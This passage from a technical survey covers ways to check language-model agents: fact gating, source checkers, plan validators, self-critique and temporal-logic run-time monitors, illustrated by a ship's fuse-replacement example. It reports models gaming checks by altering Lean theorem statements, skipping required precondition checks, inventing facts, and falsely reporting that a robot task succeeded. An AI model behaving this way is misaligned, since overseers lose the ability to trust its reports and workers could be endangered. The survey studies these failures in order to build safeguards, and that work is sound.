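The assumption about sources is much harder to satisfy, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on natural-language text do not establish it. For the medical notes, the checks covered fields, types and units, so a plausible value copied from the wrong line could pass. For contracts, the checker was another language model call, which could misread a clause in the same way as the call that extracted the fact.

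ContractNLI is a public set of questions about whether a contract supports a given statement, contradicts it, or does neither. With a DeepSeek model, 12% of the certified answers were wrong (119 of 991), and with Seed, 13% were wrong (75 of 588). The answers that the system returned without a certificate, because it had found neither support nor contradiction, were wrong slightly less often. A certificate proves that the answer follows from the admitted premises, but in these tests it did not indicate that the answer was more likely to be right.

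### Keeping the answer out of the premises

A model can also bypass the reasoner by writing the answer itself, such as `may_pull_fuse(panel3)`, as a premise. CPUNeSy's design prevents this by limiting the predicates the model may use in facts.

For a fixed set of rules, let H be the set of predicates that appear in their conclusions. Let Ω be the set of predicates that the model may use in facts, chosen to be disjoint from H. All initial facts use predicates in Ω, and the gate rejects any proposed fact that does not, so every accepted derivation of a statement with a predicate in H must apply a rule.

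*Proof.* Take a statement whose predicate is in H. Its predicate is not in Ω, so the statement is not among the initial facts, and the gate rejects it if the model proposes it. It is therefore never a premise. The only other way for a statement to enter the reasoner's conclusions is as the conclusion of a rule. ∎

This guarantee holds regardless of the model's accuracy, as long as the rules are fixed or at least separately checked. A model free to add rules could write `may_pull_fuse(X) ← open(X)` and get the same result through that rule.

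On the ship, the two rules conclude `safe_to_work_on` and `may_pull_fuse`, so those predicates make up H:

| The model writes | Does a rule conclude this predicate? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `may_pull_fuse(panel3)` | yes | the gate rejects it |
| `safe_to_work_on(panel3)` | yes | the gate rejects it |
| `de_energised(panel3)` | no | it goes on to the source check |

The restriction does not block the `de_energised` fact that put the technician in danger, because `de_energised` is an ordinary source predicate. Only the source check can block that fact.

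A designer can improve matters by making `de_energised` the conclusion of a rule:

```
de_energised(X)  ←  cannot_restart(X) ∧ locked_out(X) ∧ tested_dead(X)
```

Now the gate rejects `de_energised(panel3)` as a fact. To cause the same accident, the model would have to write three other false facts, none of them similar to "was due to be de-energised". The designer could also remove `tested_dead` from the model's vocabulary and accept it only from a test instrument. The model could still misread an entry about a lock, but its errors alone could no longer authorise the work.

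The legal test provides some evidence that the restriction helps. When the model could use any predicate, it sometimes erred by asserting the conclusion in question, and two attempts agreed on a wrong answer in 9 of 240 cases. When it could use only source predicates, no agreed answer was wrong. However, only the prompt enforced the vocabulary in those runs, and changing the prompt may have affected the model's output in other ways.

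Li and colleagues later added a real barrier and replayed the stored facts through it. In 120 cases where the right answer was no, they inserted the target conclusion as a fact, and the barrier rejected it every time. This confirms that the program does what the proof requires, but the result was almost certain in advance. In the original runs, 72 of the 1,804 facts that the model wrote in the permitted vocabulary did not match the facts behind the stories. Some of these mismatches may have been harmless, since the comparison required identical text, but the permitted vocabulary clearly allows false facts.

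### What execution adds and what gating adds

The legal test consists of 240 questions that each need a chain of two to four steps. In half of them, one link in the chain is broken, so the answer is no. These are the results with a model called K3:

| Method | All 240 questions | The 120 with a broken link |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, step by step | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Model with the relevant material supplied | 87.9% | 75.8% |
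| Logic-LM | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| One extraction, then a solver | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gated policy with two extractions | 97.1% | 98.3% |

The solver accounts for nearly all the improvement. In each of the twelve baseline failures that Li and colleagues examined, the model skipped exactly one link, which a solver cannot do.

Adding the gate did not improve accuracy further. The solver alone got 237 questions right and 2 wrong, and left 1 unanswered. The gated policy got 233 right and none wrong, and withheld 7 answers, which the table counts as errors. The difference in accuracy is not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The absence of wrong answers is encouraging, but with only 233 answers, the true error rate could be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence. The gated policy also used about twice as many tokens.

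In this test, no step compared the extracted facts with the story a second time. The gated policy relied on the restricted vocabulary and on agreement between the two attempts. Li and colleagues used ContractNLI to measure what a source check adds. They kept both sets of extracted facts unchanged and compared agreement alone with agreement plus a recheck, in which a language model rereads the contract and must confirm each fact behind the answer.

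| | DeepSeek, agreement only | DeepSeek, with recheck | Seed, agreement only | Seed, with recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,533 | 1,482 | 858 | 844 |
| Wrong | 252 | 189 | 128 | 120 |
| Withheld | 306 | 420 | 51 | 73 |

For DeepSeek, the recheck removed 63 of the 252 wrong answers, a quarter of them, along with 51 correct ones. For Seed, it removed only 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. This is better than withholding answers at random. About 14% of DeepSeek's answers were wrong before the recheck, but 55% of the answers it withheld were wrong. Even so, three quarters of DeepSeek's wrong answers and nearly all of Seed's survived both checks. (The two models answered different numbers of questions, so they are not directly comparable.)

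A designer who mainly wants accuracy on multi-step questions can get most of it from a solver. The gate helps when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but how much it helps depends on the source checker.

Li and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, and some of their figures for rival systems are hard to believe. With DeepSeek on ContractNLI, they report scores of 0% for Logic-LM and 0.2% for LINC, far below random guessing. Their records do not show whether those systems gave wrong answers or produced output that a program could not read, and they do not use these scores to rank the systems. The comparisons of one extraction with two, and of results with and without a recheck, are more trustworthy because they do not depend on how well anyone set up a rival system.

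### How good source checkers are

General tests of source checkers give a better idea of how far they are from soundness. LLM-AggreFact contains 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human verdict on whether the document supports it. Hobbs and Hinson used this collection to test three models and a system combining them, which their company sells. For each checker, they report the share of supported claims it keeps and the share of unsupported claims it catches. The average of the two is called balanced accuracy, and the best systems reached about 79.5% in November 2026.

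Two fast commercial checkers accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. A general-purpose frontier model, tested on a sample of the claims, was stricter, accepting about 80% of supported claims and rejecting about 80% of unsupported ones. Suppose a language model proposes 1,000 facts to an agent, and 50 of them lack support. At these rates, a fast checker would admit about 17 of the unsupported facts and reject about 104 of the supported ones. The frontier model would admit about 10 and reject about 193.

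Checking a single fact against a one-line log entry should be easier than checking a summary against a long article, though length explains only part of the difficulty. One of the fast checkers scored 80% on documents of under 200 words and 75% on those of 800 or more.

Models that check claims against a source can accept claims the source does not contain more often than claims it contradicts. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 claims about them. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not contain. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.5% of all unsupported claims, and the worst accepted 19.2%. Gemini 3 Flash also helped to build the test, so its score may be flattering. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a similar result. Judges that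 had the reference text accepted all 300 clean claims, but also 42 of 300 claims with additions absent from the text.

Background knowledge seems to be part of the cause. One decision mentioned a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law without describing the offence. Most models accepted the claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident with injuries. The section does cover that offence, but in this test the decision itself had to support the claim.

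The panel 3 entry can lead to the same mistake. "Was due to be de-energised at noon" neither states nor contradicts the claim that the panel is off at two o'clock, but a model that has learned that planned shutdowns usually happen may infer it.

Requiring a citation doesn't solve this, because the model can cite the entry correctly and still misread it. *OntoAct* (2026) describes an agent that learns repair knowledge from documents and applies a stronger test to some of it. If a model proposes that a symptom has a certain cause, at least one of the cited incidents must show that symptom with that cause. The agent sends a failed proposal back to the model once and discards it if the revision fails too. Proposals about which actions to forbid, or what to check before a repair, would need this test most on a ship, but the agent checks them only for the right form and at least one citation from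 the documents.

### HAIMEDA: a different check for each kind of content

No single check suits everything in a document, so a designer can use exact methods where they apply and approximate ones elsewhere. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, did this in HAIMEDA, a system for writing damage reports on medical devices. They developed it with a German expert witness whose reports are legally binding. It runs small language models on a local computer because the expert's duty of confidentiality rules out cloud services.

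Before a model writes anything, a logic program checks that the input is sufficient. For an account of the damage, for example, the input must contain either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If neither set is complete, the program prevents the model from starting.

After the model writes a section, other programs compare it with the input. They use patterns to find dates, identifiers and numbers and compare them exactly, treating 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. For ordinary sentences, they combine five similarity measures, some based on shared words and others on embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers. The system shows any discrepancies to the expert.

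Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component 100 times by inserting false content or removing necessary content:

| What the component checks | Method | False content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | logic | – | 100% |
| Dates, identifiers and numbers | patterns | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | similarity | 72% | 65% |

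The 100% means that the logic program detected every missing requirement, not that the information supplied was correct. Exact comparison still missed 17% of the false values, because a program can only compare values that its patterns match. More than a quarter of the invented statements also went undetected.

The table omits false-alarm rates, which can be high even for exact methods. In the system Hobbs and Hinson tested, a rule that compared numbers caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

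HAIMEDA's checks would probably not have caught the error about panel 3. The identifier is correct, and three of the four words in "Panel 3 is de-energised" also appear in the log entry, so the sentence would tend to pass a similarity check. Sigloch and Benzmüller recognise the general problem that a plausible invention can be very close to a true statement.

In a small trial, the expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. Total working time was 30% lower with HAIMEDA. Writing took half as long and research a third less time, but the final review, where the expert has to find the remaining false statements, took twice as long. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from one expert and six reports, and the trial did not measure what each check contributed. The expert must approve every report before anyone relies on it, whereas the ship's agent issued its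 work order as soon as the reasoner had derived it.

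## Making plans and holding the authority to act

A designer can add an approval step to the ship's agent by separating three powers:

- **Proposing:** suggesting a plan, which has no effect outside the computer.
- **Approving:** deciding whether the plan may go ahead.
- **Issuing:** sending an action to a technician, a robot or a switch.

Language models have become very good at proposing plans, but that does not settle whether they should also approve plans or have decision authority.

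### How a validator checks a plan

Approval is easiest to automate when someone has written down what each action requires and what it changes. The usual language for this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the kinds of objects, the properties they can have and the available actions. A task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. On the ship, one action could look like this:

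```
(:action pull-fuse
  :parameters (?p - panel)
  :precondition (and (de-energised ?p) (open ?p)
                     (holds-blown-fuse ?p))
  :effect (and (not (holds-blown-fuse ?p)) (empty ?p)))
```

`?p` stands for any panel. The precondition combines the two rules from the panel 3 example, so it holds exactly when the reasoner would derive `may_pull_fuse`. The effect, which is new, is that the panel no longer holds a blown fuse and its fuse holder is empty.

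Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, give the standard definitions. A state s is the set of simple statements that are true at one moment. An action a has statements it requires, Pre⁺(a), statements it forbids, Pre⁻(a), statements it makes true, Eff⁺(a), and statements it makes false, Eff⁻(a). The action is applicable in s if

Pre⁺(a) ⊆ s and Pre⁻(a) ∩ s = ∅

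and it then produces the state

s′ = (s ∖ Eff⁻(a)) ∪ Eff⁺(a)

A plan is valid if each action is applicable in the state left by the one before it and the final state satisfies the goal.

A validator is a program that checks this step by step. Suppose the domain has three more actions. `isolate` cuts the power, locks the switch and tests the circuits to de-energise the panel. `open-door` opens the panel. `insert-fuse` requires a panel that is de-energised, open and empty, and leaves it holding a good fuse. Initially, the only true statement is that panel 3 holds a blown fuse. The goal is for it to hold a good one.

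If a language model proposes to open the door, pull the fuse and insert a new one, the validator accepts the first step and rejects the second, because `de-energised` is not in the state. VAL, a widely used validator, reports the step that failed and the preconditions it lacked. The model can then add the missing step:

| Step | Action | Are the preconditions in the state? | Panel 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
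| Start | – | – | holds a blown fuse |
| 1 | `isolate` | none needed | holds a blown fuse, de-energised |
| 2 | `open-door` | none needed | holds a blown fuse, de-energised, open |
| 3 | `pull-fuse` | yes, all three | empty, de-energised, open |
| 4 | `insert-fuse` | yes, all three | holds a good fuse, de-energised, open |

The last state satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid. Finding a plan can be harder than checking one. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* that finding a plan is undecidable for some versions of PDDL, meaning that no program can solve every case.

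A plan's validity depends on the domain model and the initial state. The validator would have accepted the dangerous three-step plan if the language model that misread the maintenance log had put `de-energised` into the initial state, or if the designer had forgotten to list `de-energised` as a precondition.

PDDL also treats every statement missing from the initial state as false. This is safe for `pull-fuse`, because a panel counts as live until shown otherwise. It is dangerous for an action that restores power, because the unrecorded worker described earlier would be treated as absent.

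### LLM-Modulo and its guarantee

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed LLM-Modulo, the design mentioned earlier in which external checkers test a language model's plans. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. If a checker needs another format, such as a timeline, a converter rewrites the plan. The converter may also be a language model.
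3. A set of critics examines the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, for example whether it meets its preconditions, deadlines and resource limits. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and these may be language models.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The prompt can simply ask for another plan, name one error, list them all or suggest a correction.

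Outside this loop, an expert checks the domain model once per domain, and the user fills in missing details once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting because doing it would take too much of their time, and because a person who keeps correcting the model may end up supplying the answer.

The guarantee is simple to prove. Suppose the hard critics together accept a plan only if it is valid in the domain model. The system returns only plans the critics have accepted, so every plan it returns is valid in that model. This holds for any generator, even one that produces plans at random.

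Completeness, the guarantee of finding a plan whenever one exists, does depend on the generator. If each attempt had an independent chance p of being valid, the chance of success within k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which approaches 1 as k grows, unless p is 0. In practice the attempts are not independent. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, GPT-4 solved 34% of the problems in one attempt. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would solve more than 99%, but with VAL's feedback the system reached only 82% within fifteen rounds. Some problems are evidently much harder for the generator than others, and more attempts help less with those. On a version with misleading names for the actions and properties, the system reached only about 10%.

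The loop also cannot show that no plan exists, however many candidates the critics reject. A symbolic planner can show this by searching every reachable state, provided there are finitely many. This matters on the ship, where the right answer may be that nobody can replace a certain fuse until the next port.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue for using a language model rather than a symbolic planner as the generator because a planner accepts only problems that its language can express, whereas designers can add critics for many kinds of constraints. On a travel-planning test with budgets and preferences stated in ordinary English, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 0.7% of cases with the best prompting method. Adding critics raised its success rate about sixfold in ten rounds, but the rate remained very low.

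### The reversal on planning benchmarks

Kambhampati and colleagues argued for LLM-Modulo partly on the grounds that language models could neither plan nor check plans by themselves. In their tests, about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. When they gave the actions and properties in Blocksworld misleading names, GPT-4's success rate with one worked example fell from 34% to 4%, although the underlying problems were the same. They concluded that the models were probably retrieving plans similar to ones they had seen, rather than working out new ones.

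Language models can now plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models worked without tools, and VAL checked every plan. The symbolic planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem.

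| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, names obscured |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (best symbolic planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (common symbolic baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The versions with obscured names replaced every meaningful word with a random string. Gemini's reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the domains from their structure, so it may have used remembered strategies there. But on the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the original names, so memory does not explain most of its success. Weaker models depend more on familiar words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed the properties in Blocksworld step by step and found that an older model's share of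 valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports an even more lopsided result. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and all 48 problems in a robot-gripper domain, while one symbolic planner solved 22 and 31 respectively, and another solved 13 and 7. The comparison favours the language model because the researchers chose problems that are hard for symbolic planners and gave those planners only five minutes.

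Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu have different strengths. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about preparing children's snacks, against Maidu's 23, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, against Maidu's 31. Using the better one in each domain would have solved 279 of the 360 problems, but nobody would know in advance which one that was. Debnath and colleagues found that choosing well between a model and a planner depends more on the model's past results than on how one measures the problem's difficulty. Planners typically take seconds on one processor, while these models need large groups of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues say that symbolic planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

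Validation remains useful because its guarantee holds however well the language model plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, nearly a third, and without a validator, a user would not know which of its answers to trust. LLM-Modulo becomes more useful with a better generator because it needs fewer rounds and leaves fewer problems unsolved.

Stein and colleagues showed that a language model can sometimes help provide completeness as well. For each of 13 domains, they had GPT-5.6 Sol write a single program and prove in Lean that it returns a valid plan for every problem in the domain. The model succeeded in 12. In one domain, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he must tighten some nuts. Each spanner works only once, so the program has him pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut.

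The proof covers only problems that meet constraints supplied by the user, which here require at least as many spanners as nuts and a path without loops. Stein and colleagues also check that the model has proved the original theorem, because models sometimes change the statement or add an assumption to make Lean accept the code. For the ship, such a proof could cover every panel that meets the constraints, including panels installed later. But if a panel had two power supplies and the domain model was built on the assumption that `isolate` always cuts all power, the panel could still be live even though the proof was correct.

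### Models that check their own plans

Language models may now be able to plan, but early evidence on whether they can also approve their own plans was discouraging. Kambhampati and colleagues asked GPT-4 to colour graphs so that connected points had different colours, and then to check its own answers. Checking made the results worse, because GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

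Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results by giving the model a procedure. For each action in its plan, the model looks up the preconditions, checks whether they hold, and writes out the resulting state. If it finds a fault, it writes another plan, with the earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt. These are some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, after up to ten rounds:

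| Problems | No checking | Model checks itself | Validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Deliveries, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

(In the first row, five checks voted on each plan.) The claim that self-critique cannot help is therefore also wrong, at least for problems like these. The improvement depended largely on detailed instructions, which had the model work through the checks that a validator performs automatically. When the model was simply asked to verify the plan by reasoning about it, the success rate rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%.

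Self-checking is further from validation than the table suggests, because the two methods fail differently. With a validator, about 8.5% of the problems with 3–5 blocks ended without a valid plan, and the validator identified which ones. With self-checking, 10.7% ended without one, and the model's most common error in the researchers' analysis was accepting a wrong plan. An agent can hand an unsolved problem to a person, but it has no reason to hand over a plan it has accepted as correct, so accepting a wrong plan on the ship would be a silent error.

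Self-checking is most useful where nobody has written a formal domain model. Even without the domain definition in its checking prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 74.4% on the problems with 3–7 blocks, though its planning prompt still contained worked examples. Newer models are probably better at this. But where a PDDL model exists, as it could for replacing a fuse, there is little reason to use self-checking instead of a validator, which is faster and more reliable.

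### From an approved plan to an action

A language model that plans well may still act badly if it can issue each action itself. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) reports an experiment that gave four models 40 solvable problems. In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan before any action was executed. In the other, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the state at any point. Any action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt.

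GPT-4o had the best score on both tasks, with 77.5% for writing complete plans and 40% for acting step by step. The researchers prove that an agent that acts step by step can always do at least as well as a planner if it has enough steps, because it can read the whole problem, write the same plan and carry it out. The agents instead seem to have committed to actions before they had a complete plan.

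They also checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. Adding a second call to the same model to approve each action barely changed the share of attempts that ended with an unmet precondition (66%, compared with 67% without it). The approving call had the same history as the call that proposed the action and could not inspect the state. The extra calls also used up the limited number of steps, so 15% of attempts ran out, compared with 0.6% before.

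The agents and planners were also poor at recognising unsolvable problems. In 360 attempts at ten such problems, they said there was no solution only 32 times. When acting, they usually tried an inapplicable action instead.

The researchers deliberately chose models without built-in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current models would probably do much better. But their recommendation does not depend on the exact error rate. They want a sound validator to check every action before it happens, with no way for the model to skip the check. A rejected action would then require another attempt instead of causing an accident, though they did not test whether the agents would recover.

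Approving a plan once and then letting the model carry it out is weaker protection. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), two people independently read 100 records of agents in a simulated household and judged whether each agent had kept to its announced plan. Their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If careful readers disagree this much afterwards, a supervisor on the ship is unlikely to notice in time that an agent has left its approved plan.

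An ordinary program can avoid the problem by issuing the approved steps exactly as written. Before each step, it should recheck the preconditions using fresh readings, because the panel's state may have changed since approval. Other programs can check for violations of general safety rules while the plan runs.

Chen and colleagues build part of the check into the choice of action. A language model writes a program that picks each next action from a list of currently applicable actions. If the program picks anything else, the surrounding code chooses an action from the list at random. Every plan that reaches the goal is therefore valid, so no separate validator is needed. This works well for planning in a simulation, where a useless action only wastes time. It would be dangerous on a ship, where a randomly chosen applicable action could cut the power to a fire pump.

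### HARMONIC: language models in charge of a robot

Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, tested what happens when a language model takes over the authority to make decisions from a symbolic system. Their robot architecture, HARMONIC, has two layers. OntoAgent, the symbolic layer, normally makes the decisions, and a faster layer controls movement and reacts to obstacles. The researchers replaced OntoAgent with each of six language models and left the rest of the robot unchanged.

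The task is set on a simulated ship, where a mechanic named Daniel tells the robot that an engine is overheating. The robot has to suggest causes, help Daniel use the service log, and then fetch a new thermostat from the stores. It does not know what the thermostat looks like, so it must ask before it sets off. Before each step of a plan, OntoAgent automatically compares the preconditions with what it currently knows. If something is missing, it starts a procedure for finding out, such as asking Daniel.

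The robot then has to choose between two commands. SEARCH makes the fast layer look for the object and stop when it finds it. WAYPOINT drives the robot along a stored path, and the decision-making layer has to issue a stop command when the object comes into view. A language model takes too long to issue that command, so the robot drives past the object.

The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each did five trials using only its own knowledge and five in which it could also retrieve OntoAgent's procedures in English, for 60 trials in total. The procedure for fetching an object requires the robot to know the object's features and location before moving.

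| Result | OntoAgent | Models, own knowledge | Models, with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking the preconditions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the part | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes before reading the log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Invented facts per trial | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose SEARCH | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

The procedures helped a great deal, but some models retrieved them and then ignored them. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the fetching procedure in 80% of its trials and never followed it. The share of trials in which models expressed uncertainty rose from 43% to 93%, but the number of invented facts did not fall, so a user could not have treated cautious wording as a sign of reliability.

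The model failed to choose SEARCH in 15 trials and never recovered in any of them. By the percentages in the table, 13 of these trials were without procedures and two were with them. The robot repeated the same actions in a loop in seven trials, stalled in three, and lost track of where it was and drove in circles in one. In the other four, the model reported success without having found the thermostat. These false reports are the most worrying failures, because Daniel could see that a robot was stuck but might believe a message that the part was on its way.

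Oruganti and colleagues conclude that authority over monitoring, diagnosis and the choice of actions should stay with a symbolic system. The models still skipped checks when the instructions were available, so in their view the trouble lies in how the models work rather than in what they know. They add that nobody can certify a system as safe when its failures are unpredictable. (They refer to a system that checks preconditions in 60% of trials, but 60% was the share that acted too early, so the models checked in only 40%.)

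### Does authority have to be symbolic?

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the experiment had only one scenario and ran five trials for each model in each condition, which is enough to reveal only large differences. For example, two models invented no features of the thermostat in five trials each once they had the procedures, but the true rate for each could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

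The scoring also favours OntoAgent, because its behaviour in the scenario defined what counted as correct. Its perfect scores follow from that definition and are therefore not evidence that it would do as well in a new situation. The standard is reasonable for some measures, since a robot should find out what it is looking for before it leaves. But the models lost marks for reading the service log before suggesting causes. Many mechanics would do the same, and in this scenario the log helped to show that the thermostat needed replacing.

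Here too, models often acted too early and still completed the task. With procedures available, they acted too early in 18 of 30 trials and completed the task in 25, so both happened in at least 13 trials. Early action would still be unacceptable when a technician's life is at risk, but these results show that this scenario is a poor guide to how often a skipped check leads to failure.

The largest gap is that nobody tested a language model whose proposals had to pass a small checking program. Either OntoAgent or a language model made all the decisions. A checking program could block any command to send the robot somewhere until it had a recorded source for the thermostat's features and location, and it could leave WAYPOINT off the list of commands. That would have prevented every early departure and every choice of WAYPOINT, without requiring an ontology that took decades to build.

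Oruganti and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that adding such checks one at a time rebuilds a cognitive architecture, perhaps with more complexity and less reliability. That could well be true of a robot with hundreds of different tasks, but for a ship with a short list of dangerous actions, a few strict checks would probably be easier to write and certify.

Newer models can recover from a wrong choice, so the finding that language models do not is already out of date. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers twelve sets of robot tasks, mostly in simulation. GPT-6 Astra often noticed that an action had failed and tried something else. On RoboDojo, a set of difficult manipulation tasks, allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%. With real robots and no demonstrations, it picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials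 but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

Its reports of success were still unreliable. In one task it classified a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. It also could not recover from permanent mistakes, such as spilling a liquid or letting a part fall out of reach. It was slow, averaging more than three hours per attempt on RoboDojo with the larger limit. In the trials with real robots, a person judged whether each task had succeeded, and an operator held an emergency stop.

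The same research gives some support for letting a language model approve actions where no formal check is available. A smaller model trained for robot control succeeded in 5.8% of RoboDojo tasks when it carried out GPT-6 Astra's subgoals directly. Success rose to 25.8% when GPT-6 Astra could review the smaller model's movements in groups of four and change or reject them before the robot made them. GPT-6 Astra scored 15.6% when it controlled the robot alone. An imperfect reviewer is better than none in these tasks, because PDDL preconditions are hard to write for conditions such as whether a gripper is holding a mug securely.

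The designer can assign authority separately for each kind of action. People can specify and measure the conditions for pulling a fuse, so an ordinary program should have the authority to order it, based on instrument readings rather than a language model's account of the log. Once the panel is locked out and tested, a language model could reasonably control the robot hand that grips the fuse, because a dropped fuse is easy to replace.

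## Checking actions against rules at run time

A program that issues approved steps should use a run-time monitor to recheck each one just before it happens. The monitor receives the proposed action and the current state, and if the action would break a stated rule, the monitor blocks it, replaces it or refers it to a person. Unlike a validator, which checks a whole plan before execution, a monitor also works with an agent that chooses one action at a time.

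### A rule about order, and its automaton

Many safety rules concern the order of events. Suppose nobody on the ship may pull the fuse in panel 3 until a test with an instrument has shown no voltage there. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents, points out that a policy that evaluates each request separately cannot express this rule, because whether a request is allowed depends on what happened earlier. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that temporal logic has become the dominant language for such rules.

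Linear temporal logic treats a run of the agent as a sequence of steps, with each simple statement true or false at each step. It adds several operators to ordinary logic, and two are enough here:

- **Always:** G φ is true at a step if φ is true at that step and at every later one.
- **Until:** φ U ψ is true at a step if ψ is true then or later, and φ is true at every step before ψ first becomes true.

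Let `pull` mean that a technician pulls the fuse from panel 3, and let `test` mean that an instrument test finds no voltage in it. A natural first attempt at the rule is ¬pull U test. But this also requires somebody to test the panel eventually, so a crew that never touched panel 3 would break it. The rule should allow for that case:

(¬pull U test) ∨ G ¬pull

A program can turn this formula into an automaton, a small machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state as events occur:

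| Current state | After `test` | After `pull` | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cleared | Broken | Waiting |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The automaton starts in Waiting. Before each action, the monitor works out which state the action would lead to, and blocks it if the answer is Broken. Here are three proposed actions in a row:

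| Proposed action | State before | Would lead to | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the panel's door | Waiting | Waiting | allowed | Waiting |
| Pull the fuse | Waiting | Broken | blocked | Waiting |
| Test the panel, which turns out to be dead | Waiting | Cleared | allowed | Cleared |

The blocked action never happens, so the automaton stays in Waiting. The monitor allows the test whatever its result, but the automaton moves to Cleared only when the instrument shows no voltage. If the agent then proposes again to pull the fuse, the monitor allows it.

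The monitor has to store only the current state, however long the ship has been at sea. This works because a run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Logicians call such rules safety properties. *Agentproof* (2026), which also compiles rules for agents into automata, found that all 15 practical policies it examined were safety properties. A rule that something must happen eventually is different. The agent can still comply as long as it is running, so the most a monitor can do is prevent it from finishing before it has complied.

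### Enforcing rules on a household robot

An early test of this approach with a language model used a simulated household and a real Spot robot. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built the monitor as follows:

1. An expert writes each rule in English, such as that the robot must close the fridge if it has opened it.
2. GPT-4 translates the rules into temporal logic, and the expert checks the formulas.
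3. A program joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
4. When GPT-4, acting as the agent, proposes an action that would break a rule, the monitor removes it. GPT-4 then explains the violation in English and proposes another action.

The automaton alone determines whether an action is allowed, and the language model only puts the explanation into words. In one run, the agent put a book on a shelf and then tried to stop, although the rules still required it to visit the television and deliver some mail. The monitor blocked the stop, and the agent continued.

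In the simulation, each task had one to five rules. One set of tests had rules only about the order in which the robot entered rooms, and the other also had rules about objects.

| Agent | Room rules: task completed | Room rules: all obeyed | Object rules: task completed | Object rules: all obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Expert-worded rules in the prompt | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
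| Monitor, translations unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor, translations checked | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

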